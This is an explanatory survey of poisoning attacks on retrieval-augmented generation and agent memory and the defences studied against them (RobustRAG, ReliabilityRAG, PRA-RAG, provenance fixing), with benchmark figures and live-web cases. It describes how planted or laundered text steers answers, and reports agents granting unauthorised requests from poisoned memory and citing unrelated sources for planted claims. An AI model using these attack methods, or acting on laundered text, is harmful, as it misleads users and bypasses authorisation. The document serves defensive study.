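For each question, every source returns its five best documents. The system links documents with similar content, and a graph neural network (a model that works on linked items) gives each document a credibility score between 0 and 1. The network uses the links along with features such as length, keywords and emotional tone. If a score is uncertain, a language model checks the document against common sense, and the network scores it again. The system discards documents with low scores, then updates its rating of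 each source:

new reliability = β × old reliability + (1 − β) × average credibility of the source's latest documents

The constant β sets how slowly the rating changes. With β = 0.9, a source that starts at 0.5 and keeps returning documents with an average credibility of 0.1 would fall to 0.46 after one question and about 0.24 after ten. The ratings feed back into the links between documents, so a source's record affects how the system treats later documents from that source.

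Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models and four collections, using 50 trials of 50 questions for each combination. They used the attack by Zou and colleagues and a subtler one of their own, which makes small, varied changes to genuine documents. The table gives results for the largest model, DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they include every answer that a judge model marked wrong, whether or not the attack caused the error.

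| Collection | Attack by Zou and colleagues, no defence | Same attack, SecureCollaRAG | Subtler attack, no defence | Same attack, SecureCollaRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 78.8% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| Finance | 93.1% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 6.1% |
| Natural Questions | 72.9% | 16.1% | 65.0% | 27.1% |
| HotpotQA | 50.5% | 12.4% | 58.1% | 23.0% |

These are large reductions, but document screening in general may account for some of them. FilterRAG, a simpler defence that removes documents with unusually dense keywords, came close to SecureCollaRAG in several tests. On clinical notes it allowed 8.5% wrong answers under the attack by Zou and colleagues, and with another language model, Qwen-2.5-14B, it allowed fewer wrong answers than SecureCollaRAG (14.3% compared with 23.8%). SecureCollaRAG's lead was usually larger against the subtler attack.

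SecureCollaRAG's common-sense check also reduced errors. On clinical notes with DeepSeek-V3, the system misjudged fewer than 7% of both good and bad documents with the check, and between 7% and 20% without it. Because the check relies on general knowledge, it is unlikely to detect a plausible but incorrect drug dose.

The reliability ratings clearly separated honest sources (0.885) from malicious ones (0.018) on clinical notes in the attack by Zou and colleagues. In the subtler attack, the ratings were closer, at 0.818 and 0.287. Wang and colleagues did not test a source that returns good documents until it earns a high rating and then starts returning false ones. They also trained the network on poisoned documents made with their own subtler attack, so it might do worse against a different kind of attack.

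The paper includes a proof that the risk of misjudging a document is at most:

ε + (1 − ε) × e^(−γ)

Here γ is how far apart the network places good and malicious documents, and ε is the chance that it fails to separate them by that distance. The bound is low only if the network separates them well, and the proof largely assumes that it does. The paper's plots show good and malicious documents mixed together under the attack that is hardest to detect, so the guarantee is weakest there.

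SecureCollaRAG also assumes that fewer than half the sources are malicious and that the malicious ones act independently. These assumptions are reasonable for a fixed group of hospitals that know one another. But on the open web, one attacker can set up several sites that support the same false claim, and a system that trusts sources more when they agree could rate those sites above an honest source that contradicts them.

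## Limiting how far a few false documents can sway the answer

A system can limit how much any single document affects the answer, even without reliable trust values. In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved documents together, so one persuasive document can outweigh all the others.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their attack, CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. They ran two versions of it on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The system retrieved five texts per question and used one of four OpenAI models, all now old. It gave the attacker's answer to between 84% and 98% of the questions. The attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions when it was also limited to one text.

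Adding honest text to the context did little to stop the CorruptRAG attack. Its success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of 5. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added texts that supported the correct answer on Natural Questions, the success rate of one version of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80%. The same change cut the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues from 69% to 14%. A language model asked to screen for attacks caught only 10% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

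The alternative is to isolate the documents and then aggregate the answers. The model answers the question once for each document, with no other document in its context, and a fixed rule combines the results. A planted document can change its own answer but not the answers from the others. It can't persuade the model to disregard the other documents, because the model never reads them together. (A panel of several models that all read the same pooled context lacks this protection, since the planted text reaches every one of them.)

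### How many false documents a vote can survive

The simplest rule for combining answers is a majority vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents for a multiple-choice question. Seven lead the model to answer A, two lead it to answer B, and one doesn't contain an answer, so the model abstains. A leads by five votes.

An attacker who wants the system to answer B can do the most damage by replacing documents that support A. Each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so A's lead shrinks by two. An attacker who can only add documents shrinks the lead by one with each addition.

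| False documents | Votes for A and B if they replace supporters of A | Votes for A and B if they join the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | 7 to 2 |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | 7 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 7 to 5 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 7 to 6 |
| 5 | 2 to 7 | 7 to 7 |

The correct answer survives two replacements but not three. It survives four additions, and a fifth produces a tie. In general, a lead of *M* survives *r* replacements if *M* > 2*r*, and *a* additions if *M* > *a*.

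Most systems retrieve a fixed number of documents, so the usual case falls between these two. A planted document that enters the top ten pushes out the document that was ranked tenth. If the displaced document supported A, the effect is the same as a replacement. If it supported B or had no answer, A loses no support.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a vote can survive k′ planted documents. The test drops the k′ lowest-ranked genuine documents and counts the votes of the rest. The result is safe if the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes. For example, if seven documents support A, two support B and one gives no answer, a test with k′ = 3 drops the three lowest-ranked. If those are the two for B and the one without an answer, the count is 7 to 0 and A is safe. If all three support A, the count is 4 to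 2 and A is not safe.

The margin protects whatever answer the genuine documents give, whether or not it is true. Seven pages containing the same copied mistake would have the same lead as seven pages with independently checked facts.

### RobustRAG: combining answers written in free text

Votes are easy to count when every answer is a multiple-choice letter. In free text, a simple count would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, although they mean the same thing. RobustRAG, a defence built by Xiang and colleagues, was the first to offer a guarantee for free text. It can combine the answers in two ways.

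The first counts keywords:

1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups of neighbours in the ranking. By default each group contains one passage.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The system extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer. It counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a word in a planted passage gains nothing.
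4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least t = min(α × n, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
5. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

For short answers, the default settings are α = 0.2 and β = 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, t is 2, and a keyword that appears only in one planted passage's answer is dropped. This works when at least six passages produce an answer. With five or fewer, t is at most 1, so the attacker's keyword stays in and the model has to choose between it and the right one.

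Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a whole paragraph. The second method, decoding aggregation, therefore combines the model's predictions as it writes the answer. For each new token, the model calculates probabilities from each passage separately, and the system adds them up. If the top token's total exceeds the second-highest total by more than a threshold η, the system uses that token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen with no documents.

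No probability is greater than 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the totals from the genuine passages are 6.2 for "Everest" and 1.5 for "Fuji", one added passage can raise "Fuji" to 2.5 at most. The fallback also limits the damage when the totals are close, because an attacker can't plant anything in an answer that uses no documents. This method needs the model's token probabilities, whereas keyword aggregation works with any model that returns text.

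### What RobustRAG's certificate guarantees

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, whereas a robustness certificate covers every attack within a stated limit. For RobustRAG, the limit is the number of planted passages. The attacker may write anything in them, place them at any rank, and know the question, the model and the defence.

To certify a keyword-based answer, Xiang and colleagues start with the keyword counts from the genuine passages. Some counts are so high that the keyword will always pass the threshold, and some are so low that one planted passage can't raise them enough to pass. The attacker can affect only whether the keywords in between pass. The procedure tries every combination of these keywords, generates an answer for each, and records the worst result. A question is certified only if every possible answer is correct. If more than about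 15 keywords fall in between, there are too many combinations to try, and the question counts as a failure.

The table gives results for Llama 2 with ten retrieved passages, one of which may be malicious. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news. Another language model scored the biographies out of 100. Each question set had 100 questions, and there were 50 biographies.

| Task and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
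|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies, keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The certificate is much weaker for free-text answers than for multiple choice. On Natural Questions, it covers only about a third of the questions, even though the attacker controls one passage in ten.

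RobustRAG with keywords was more accurate under real attacks than its certified 31%. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction in one passage, ordinary RAG answered 2% of the Natural Questions set correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 93%. RobustRAG answered 55% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 10%. Its accuracy was also 55% when they planted a false statement instead of an instruction. Its accuracy on this set against the best possible attack is therefore between 31% and 55%.

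The certificate can be used to test a system, but it can't label individual answers as safe, because calculating it requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, and an operator has neither when a user asks a new question. It also no longer holds if the attacker gets more passages into the results than the limit allows.

### ReliabilityRAG: choosing documents that agree

RobustRAG builds its final answer from keywords, which is why the quality of the biographies fell. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. The model then reads the chosen documents together in full.

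The system first answers the question from each document alone and discards any document that yields the answer "I don't know". A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one statement supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another, then compares every pair of answers. The system builds a graph with one point for each document and connects two documents if the NLI model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that their answers contradict each other. Finally, it looks for the largest set of documents in which no two are connected, known as a maximum independent set.

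The system uses search rank to choose between sets of equal size. In an example from Shen and colleagues, five documents contain two such sets, one with documents 1, 2 and 3 and the other with documents 1, 2 and 5. The system picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

Finding the largest set can take exponential time, but this hardly matters for a short list. Twenty documents have about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

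The guarantee depends on how often the NLI model makes mistakes. Let k be the number of retrieved documents and m the number of genuine ones. ε₁ is the chance that the NLI model finds a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses one between a genuine and a planted answer. The theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that:

ε₁ < μ ÷ m

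ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) ÷ ((1 + δ) × e × m)

Here μ is a constant between 0 and ½, δ is a small positive constant and e is about 2.718. Under these conditions, the chance that the chosen set contains a planted document shrinks exponentially as k grows. If the NLI model made no errors, the system would pick exactly the genuine documents whenever they were the majority.

With two planted documents out of ten and μ = 0.4, the limits are about 5% for ε₁ and 17% for ε₂. With ten planted out of fifty, the limit for ε₁ falls to 1%, because more genuine documents mean more chances for a false contradiction. Shen and colleagues report that their NLI model was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests use other kinds of text, so they don't measure ε₁ or ε₂ directly, but the results suggest a 1% limit is hard to meet. The theorem also holds only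 when k is large enough, so the experiments are better evidence when there are ten documents.

In those experiments, one of ten documents, ranked either first or last, contained a planted instruction. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern for planted false statements.

| Method | Natural Questions: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
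|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG kept almost all the accuracy of ordinary RAG when there was no attack. Its biographies scored nearly 20 points higher than RobustRAG's, which is a real advance for long answers, but its lead on Natural Questions was only two points when the attacker controlled the top-ranked document.

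### How far search rank can be trusted

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG relies more heavily on rank. It draws 20 samples of two documents each from the top 50, generates an answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it.

With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, accuracy was 68.6% without an attack. It was the same with a planted document at rank 50 but fell to 60.8% with one at rank 1. In another test, accuracy fell only gradually as the attacker took over up to 40% of the 50 documents, while RobustRAG's fell much faster. But the attacker's documents always held the lowest ranks in that test. At the default weights, the bottom 20 documents together receive less than 4% of the draws, so most of the planted documents were never read. A planted document at rank 1 would appear in about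 four of the 20 samples.

The fairness of this test depends on whether attackers can get documents to the top of the search results. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the first results. Xiang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ReliabilityRAG, had earlier declined to trust rank because attackers can manipulate it.

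Trusting rank is reasonable for a large web search engine, which uses many signals besides the words on the page. It doesn't work for a company index that ranks by embedding similarity alone, because a planted text can easily come first, as it did every time in Karunanidhi's test. The operator of such an index could order documents by source trust instead.

### PRA-RAG: finding the centre of the retrieved passages

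RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need a separate model answer for each document or sample. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing embeddings before the model writes anything.

By default, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It represents each combination by joining the embeddings of its passages, and measures the distance between two combinations as the angle between them. For each combination, it finds the radius of the smallest ball centered on it that contains more than half of all the combinations. It selects the combination with the smallest radius, since that one is closest to what most of the passages have in common. It then averages the embeddings of the three selected passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and passes the result to the model.

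This relies on most combinations being free of poison. If K is the number of retrieved passages, n the size of each combination and ε the number of planted passages, the condition is:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. If one of eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 combinations of three are clean. If two are planted, only 20 are clean, so the condition fails when a quarter of the passages are planted. The condition is harder to meet with larger combinations, because each is more likely to include a planted passage.

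The paper proves that planted passages can move the winning combination by an angle of at most 2R, where R is the radius of a ball that still contains a majority after the attack. Finding the exact centre is slow, so the system uses an approximation, which raises the limit to 3R.

This limit applies to embeddings, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct. It is also loose, as its average in the main experiments ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model, the collection and the attack. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit above 90 degrees rules out very little.

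The proof also doesn't by itself show that the winning passages are clean. To show that, the paper's appendix assumes that clean combinations lie close together and that any combination with a planted passage lies farther out. The main text, however, denies assuming such a strict separation. A genuine passage with one number changed would break the assumption. In Patil's experiment, passages like that were almost identical to the originals by embedding similarity.

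The measured results are better than the theory. Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with earlier defences, including TrustRAG, under the attack by Zou and colleagues. TrustRAG filters passages partly by checking them against the model's own knowledge. Tan and colleagues describe the poisoning rate as 20%, but 20% of eight passages rounds down to one. Each pair of figures gives accuracy under attack, then attack success, both with Mistral-7B.

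| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% / 46% | 33% / 18% | 17% / 48% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66% / 9% | 66% / 12% | 56% / 24% |
| TrustRAG | 62% / 3% | 64% / 8% | 45% / 10% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 37% / 3% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success in every column, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG led by 19 percentage points in correct answers and retained 98% of its utility, compared with 76% for PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG is the better choice when a false answer does much more harm than no answer, and RobustRAG is better when users mostly need the question answered.

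Much of PRA-RAG's low attack success rate comes from averaging the embeddings. When the system instead gave the model the three selected passages as ordinary text, attacks succeeded 9% of the time on Natural Questions, the same rate as against RobustRAG.

PRA-RAG also worked against CorruptRAG. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the attack succeeded 86% to 94% of the time when GPT-3.5 Turbo read five texts together. Tan and colleagues tested the same model with PRA-RAG and eight retrieved passages, and the attack succeeded 0% to 6% of the time. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a gap this large is good evidence that a single document loses most of its power to change the answer when the system limits its influence.

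### What these methods cost

With ten separate passages, RobustRAG makes ten model calls for the first answers and one more for the final answer. Xiang and colleagues found it 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG. The slowdown is less than elevenfold because each of the first ten calls reads only one passage. ReliabilityRAG makes the same number of model calls for ten documents, plus up to 45 comparisons by the much smaller NLI model.

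PRA-RAG needs only one answer from the model, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of passages. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, PRA-RAG took 6 seconds per question for 8 passages, 18 seconds for 12 and 68 seconds for 16. Tan and colleagues cut the time for 16 passages to 11 seconds by checking a random sample of 200 combinations. They measured 27 seconds for RobustRAG with 8 passages on the same task.

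When there is no attack, the accuracy lost by using these defenses varies by model. In the same comparison, RobustRAG was more accurate than ordinary RAG on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B (67% compared with 61%). With Vicuna-7B, accuracy fell from 67% to 48% with RobustRAG and to 53% with PRA-RAG. Operators should therefore measure the loss on the model their system will use.

Larger groups of passages can reduce RobustRAG's loss. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, decoding aggregation lost 7 percentage points with one passage per group and none with three. But ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so one planted passage corrupts one of four answers instead of one of ten. As a result, fewer questions can be certified.

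Isolation works poorly for questions whose answer depends on combining several documents. Suppose someone asks which of two bridges is longer, and each bridge's length is in a different document. Neither document alone answers the question, so the model should reply "I don't know" when given either one by itself. ReliabilityRAG would then discard the only two useful documents. RobustRAG could answer only if both happened to be in the same group.

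RobustRAG loses less accuracy on HotpotQA, which contains questions like this, than the example suggests. Without an attack, it scored 57% with Mistral-7B and 44% with Vicuna-7B, while ordinary RAG scored 55% with both. The models may have already known some of the missing facts, but they wouldn't know those in a company's private documents. Splitting the question into one lookup per bridge and voting on each length separately would avoid the problem when the parts are easy to identify.

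A majority rule can also reject new information. When a building regulation changes, the index may contain one amendment and six older documents that give the previous value. The amendment contradicts the others, so ReliabilityRAG would leave it out, as it would a forgery. Removing superseded documents from the index or filtering by effective date before the vote prevents this.

### When most of the retrieved documents are false

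None of these methods works when planted documents are the majority. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't find the right answer from such a set without outside knowledge. ReliabilityRAG can make matters worse, because the attacker's documents then form the largest consistent set, and the system removes the genuine documents that might have raised doubts.

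The attacker often needs fewer than half of the top-k documents, because only documents that answer the question count toward the vote. In a sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that for most questions, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts supported the correct answer. If two do, three planted texts win the vote and two tie it. An operator choosing a limit for a certificate should therefore count how many genuine documents usually answer a question, which may be far fewer than the system retrieves.

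Retrieving more documents helps if the extra ones contain the answer and the attacker can't respond by adding more false ones. When Xiang and colleagues increased the number of passages from 2 to 20, both accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy rose, though the gains were smaller after 10 because lower-ranked passages added little relevant information. Extra texts barely weakened the CorruptRAG attack when all the texts were combined in one context, so retrieving more documents is useful mainly when the system limits the influence of each one.

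An attacker who can fill the top ten results with ten planted documents would hold half of the top twenty. Retrieving fifty would reduce that share to a fifth, but the attacker would still win the vote unless more than ten of the other forty documents answered the question correctly. On a narrow subject, there may not be that many. If the town library's own page is the only genuine source for its Sunday hours, retrieving more documents adds no correct votes, and two planted pages are enough to outvote it.

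## Checking that agreeing sources are independent

Two planted pages can outvote the library's own page because each document gets one vote, and one person can write as many documents as they like. Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they did not take the claim from one another.

Several documents often trace back to one source, even when nobody is attacking. If a business directory lists the wrong Sunday hours for the library, a tourist site may copy the directory and a local newspaper may copy the tourist site. News agencies supply the same article to many papers. One company can own several review sites, and one person can run dozens of forum accounts. A retriever treats each of these pages as a separate document.

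### What three agreeing sources are worth

Suppose a system starts with even odds that the library opens at 10 on Sundays, then finds three sources that state this. Each source has an 80% chance of stating it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so by Bayes' rule each independent source multiplies the odds by four. If all three are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If two of them copied the third without checking, they add no evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

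Usually the system doesn't know whether the sources copied. Suppose there is an even chance that all three statements have one origin. The chance of seeing all three is then:

if the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656

if the claim is false: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104

The probability that the claim is true is 0.656 ÷ (0.656 + 0.104), or about 86%.

This is closer to 80% than to 98.5% because unanimous agreement is itself a sign of copying. Three independent sources would all state the claim only 26% of the time, while one source and its two copies would do so 50% of the time. Seeing all three therefore raises the chance of a common origin from 50% to 66%. With ten unanimous sources and the same even chance of copying, the probability that the claim is true falls to 82%, since ten independent sources with these error rates would rarely all agree. (This assumes that the system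 chose the ten before it knew what they said.)

| Where the three statements came from | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 98.5% |
| One source and two copies | 80% |
| An even chance of either | 86% |
| One attacker, who would make the claim whether or not it was true | 50% |

The last row is the worst case for a defender. The attacker's pages should not change the odds, but a system that treats them as independent sources will assign a 98.5% probability to their answer.

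Checking where documents came from can therefore help more than retrieving extra ones. In the example, evidence that cuts the chance of a common origin from 50% to 10% raises the probability from 86% to 95%.

### A system's own summaries as false witnesses

An AI system can also produce false agreement by itself. Suppose an assistant reads a forum post, saves a summary of it, and later retrieves both. The two agree, but the summary adds no evidence. If the summary leaves out its source, a later check cannot connect it to the post.

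Such omissions are common. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested six language models on writing an agent's stored notes. In one set of scenarios, the final summary removed or weakened the source's standing in 87% to 100% of cases.

Summaries can also remove doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) planted a tentative, false claim that a user named Alice was an administrator. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, rewrote it as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. With memory poisoned through Mem0, two of Anthropic's models granted 72% of unauthorised requests. Tagging the note as unverified lowered this to 52% for one model and 46% for the other.

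### How an untrusted origin can be disguised

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this process laundering: an untrusted statement loses the signs of its origin but keeps its effect. The paper concerns AI agents that store notes and later act on them, for example by making a payment. It describes three ways to launder a statement:

- The agent summarises an untrusted page in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own.
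- A trusted tool receives the attacker's text and returns it, so the text appears to come from the tool.
- The attacker plants several items that agree, and the system takes their number for corroboration.

Many defences decide how far to trust a note from its content or from its lineage, a record of which earlier items it came from. Louck argues that an attacker can alter both. The paper calls a defence D malleable if, for some item x and some series of laundering steps τ:

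D(τ(x)) > D(x)

D(x) is the level of authority the defence gives item x, ranging from untrusted, through the agent's own notes, to trusted. A defence is malleable if laundering an item can raise its level without approval from the user or any trusted party.

The theorem has three parts. A defence that relies on content, or on a lineage record that laundering can alter, will eventually let an untrusted item authorise a consequential action. Any defence that does not record an item's origin when the system first writes it has the same weakness. A defence is safe if it fixes the origin at that point and raises the item's authority only when at least k independent trusted parties confirm the item or the user approves the specific action.

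These results depend on the system labeling every item's origin correctly. It must take the label from the channel the item arrived on, never from the text, and the channel must be authenticated. The proof also uses a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2. Software checked all 3,270 states the safe design could reach. Louck extends the safety result to larger systems with a further argument, checked partly by software and partly by hand.

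The first part of the theorem nearly follows from its definitions, since an attacker who can change everything a defence looks at can presumably fool it. It also needs an exception for defences that refuse every action, which are safe but useless. In Louck's own tests, a language model judging notes for malice stopped every laundered attack only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 26% of the attacks succeeded. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about defences that let useful information through.

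### Fixing the origin when the system writes

Under the proposed rule, as under Patil's, a summary or a tool's output takes the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. A claim of verification inside a text doesn't raise its trust level, so an untrusted web page stays untrusted even if an attacker writes "bank-confirmed" in it.

Louck compared this rule with other defences on eight language models. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

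| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking data within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Fixing origin at writing | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow almost directly from the rule, because the test gave every item a correct label. Louck also wrote the test and built its versions of the rival defences, so their results may differ from those of the original products. The test does show that laundering works on current designs, including two that blocked every direct attack. In a further test, the rule stopped four attacks published by other researchers, which had succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent.

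The definition of independence is the most useful part for judging agreement. Two trusted parties count separately only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and share no upstream source of data. For example, a company's internal register and a bank's confirmation service would count separately, but two services from one vendor would not. Louck tested what happens when an attacker takes over some of the trusted parties.

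| Parties the attacker controls | Confirmations needed | Simple count | Count that checks for shared domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The figures are attack success rates. Checking domains greatly reduced them when the two parties were connected, but it works only for connections the system knows about. If two registers secretly buy their data from the same supplier, the system will count them as two independent sources.

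The rule governs actions, so it gives little protection to a system that only answers questions. Louck reports that planted notes still biased answers under every defence tested, including this one. A question-answering system can still use the labelling, however. If each summary is labelled with the documents it came from, the system can count each document once without counting the summary as another source.

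Karunanidhi's trust ranking assumes that attackers cannot raise the trust level of their own notes. In response to the argument, Karunanidhi accepts that laundering puts this assumption in doubt. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) adds that a correct origin label doesn't stop an attacker from replaying, reordering or leaving out a user's genuine messages.

### Many searches that lead to the same page

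Correct labels are harder to obtain on the open web, where strangers can add text to pages that already have a good reputation. In a study of user-generated content, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech examined how this affects deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and found that the searches kept returning the same pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 differently worded questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

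Sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. To test an attack without altering the live web, Zhang and colleagues built GeoStorm, a program that sits between an agent and its search engine. GeoStorm changed the search results only when they included a chosen page. It then added about 13 words to the short extract of that page the agent received, promoting a fictional product or business.

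The table shows how often the finished report named the fictional product or business. The attack used either the one user-written page that the agent retrieved most often for the topic or the three it retrieved most often.

| Agent | One page, when retrieved | One page, all runs | Three pages, when any was retrieved | Three pages, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 51% | 31% | 62% | 41% |
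| STORM | 49% | 37% | 52% | 46% |
| OmniThink | 38% | 22% | 42% | 33% |

The study's headline range of 38% to 51% for one altered page covers only the runs in which the agent retrieved that page. Across all runs, the range was 22% to 37%. Spreading the text over three pages raised both ranges, mainly because the agent was more likely to retrieve at least one of them.

Planted text still affected the agents' reports when most of the text they retrieved was genuine. In another test, the agents received full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted words made up at most about 4% of everything the agents retrieved. When an agent retrieved an altered thread, it named the fictional item in its report 30% to 53% of the time.

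The reports could also make one source look like several. In one example, OmniThink recommended Sol Azteca, a fictional restaurant in Austin, and repeated the planted text's claim that it was a local favourite. For its praise of the food, the report cited the websites of two real restaurants, neither of which could have been the source. A reader counting citations would have found two apparent sources for a claim that came from an altered Reddit thread.

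All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and people often consult forums on the topics tested, so the rates may not apply to current products or other subjects. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without publishing false text on the real web, but they did count the agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research.

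### The cost of three defences

The simplest response is to exclude user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such platforms in Co-STORM, and the average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The agent did not run more searches to replace the lost pages. The reports' average score from a grading model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

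The paper describes this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that their measures barely capture the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it. Excluding the blocklisted sites therefore seems to do little harm to answers about law or chemistry, and more harm to answers about which plumber to call. It also doesn't exclude smaller forums or hacked websites that are missing from the blocklist.

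The second defence screens each page before the agent uses it. Having a language model check only the user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The study doesn't report what share of planted text such a model would catch, so it doesn't establish that this kind of screening fails. It also tested three filters that need less computation and are based on how predictable the text is. All three did poorly, with AUROC values between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter that rejects odd wording would discard genuine posts first.

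The third defence is to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. Their similarity averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80. The attack had changed too little of the report to stand out. An operator would also have no clean report to compare against, and rerunning the research might retrieve the same altered page.

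Counting sources might work better. When only one page is altered, no other page mentions the fictional restaurant, so the system could flag the recommendation for having a single source. The study did not test this, and the check would also flag a real restaurant with only one review.

### Manipulated answers on the live web

Companies already plant such text. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental treatments, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said sellers were posting there to influence chatbots. Zhang and colleagues then ran their simulation on 460 questions about poorly tested supplements, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist.

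A demonstration in China showed how one person can create many sources that agree. For a television programme broadcast in March 2026, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with impossible features such as "quantum-entanglement sensors". China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how he used software sold openly online to publish AI-written reviews attributed to invented customers and experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the device, and three days later several platforms were recommending it.

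Three accounts of this case differ in wording and detail, but they all describe the same broadcast, so they count as one source for what happened. China Daily reports that two AI models recommended the wristband within hours, while Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) gives the delay as days. China Media Project calls the product a smartwatch.

An attacker doesn't need several agreeing sources on a subject that nobody else has written about. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote a page on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims within 24 hours.

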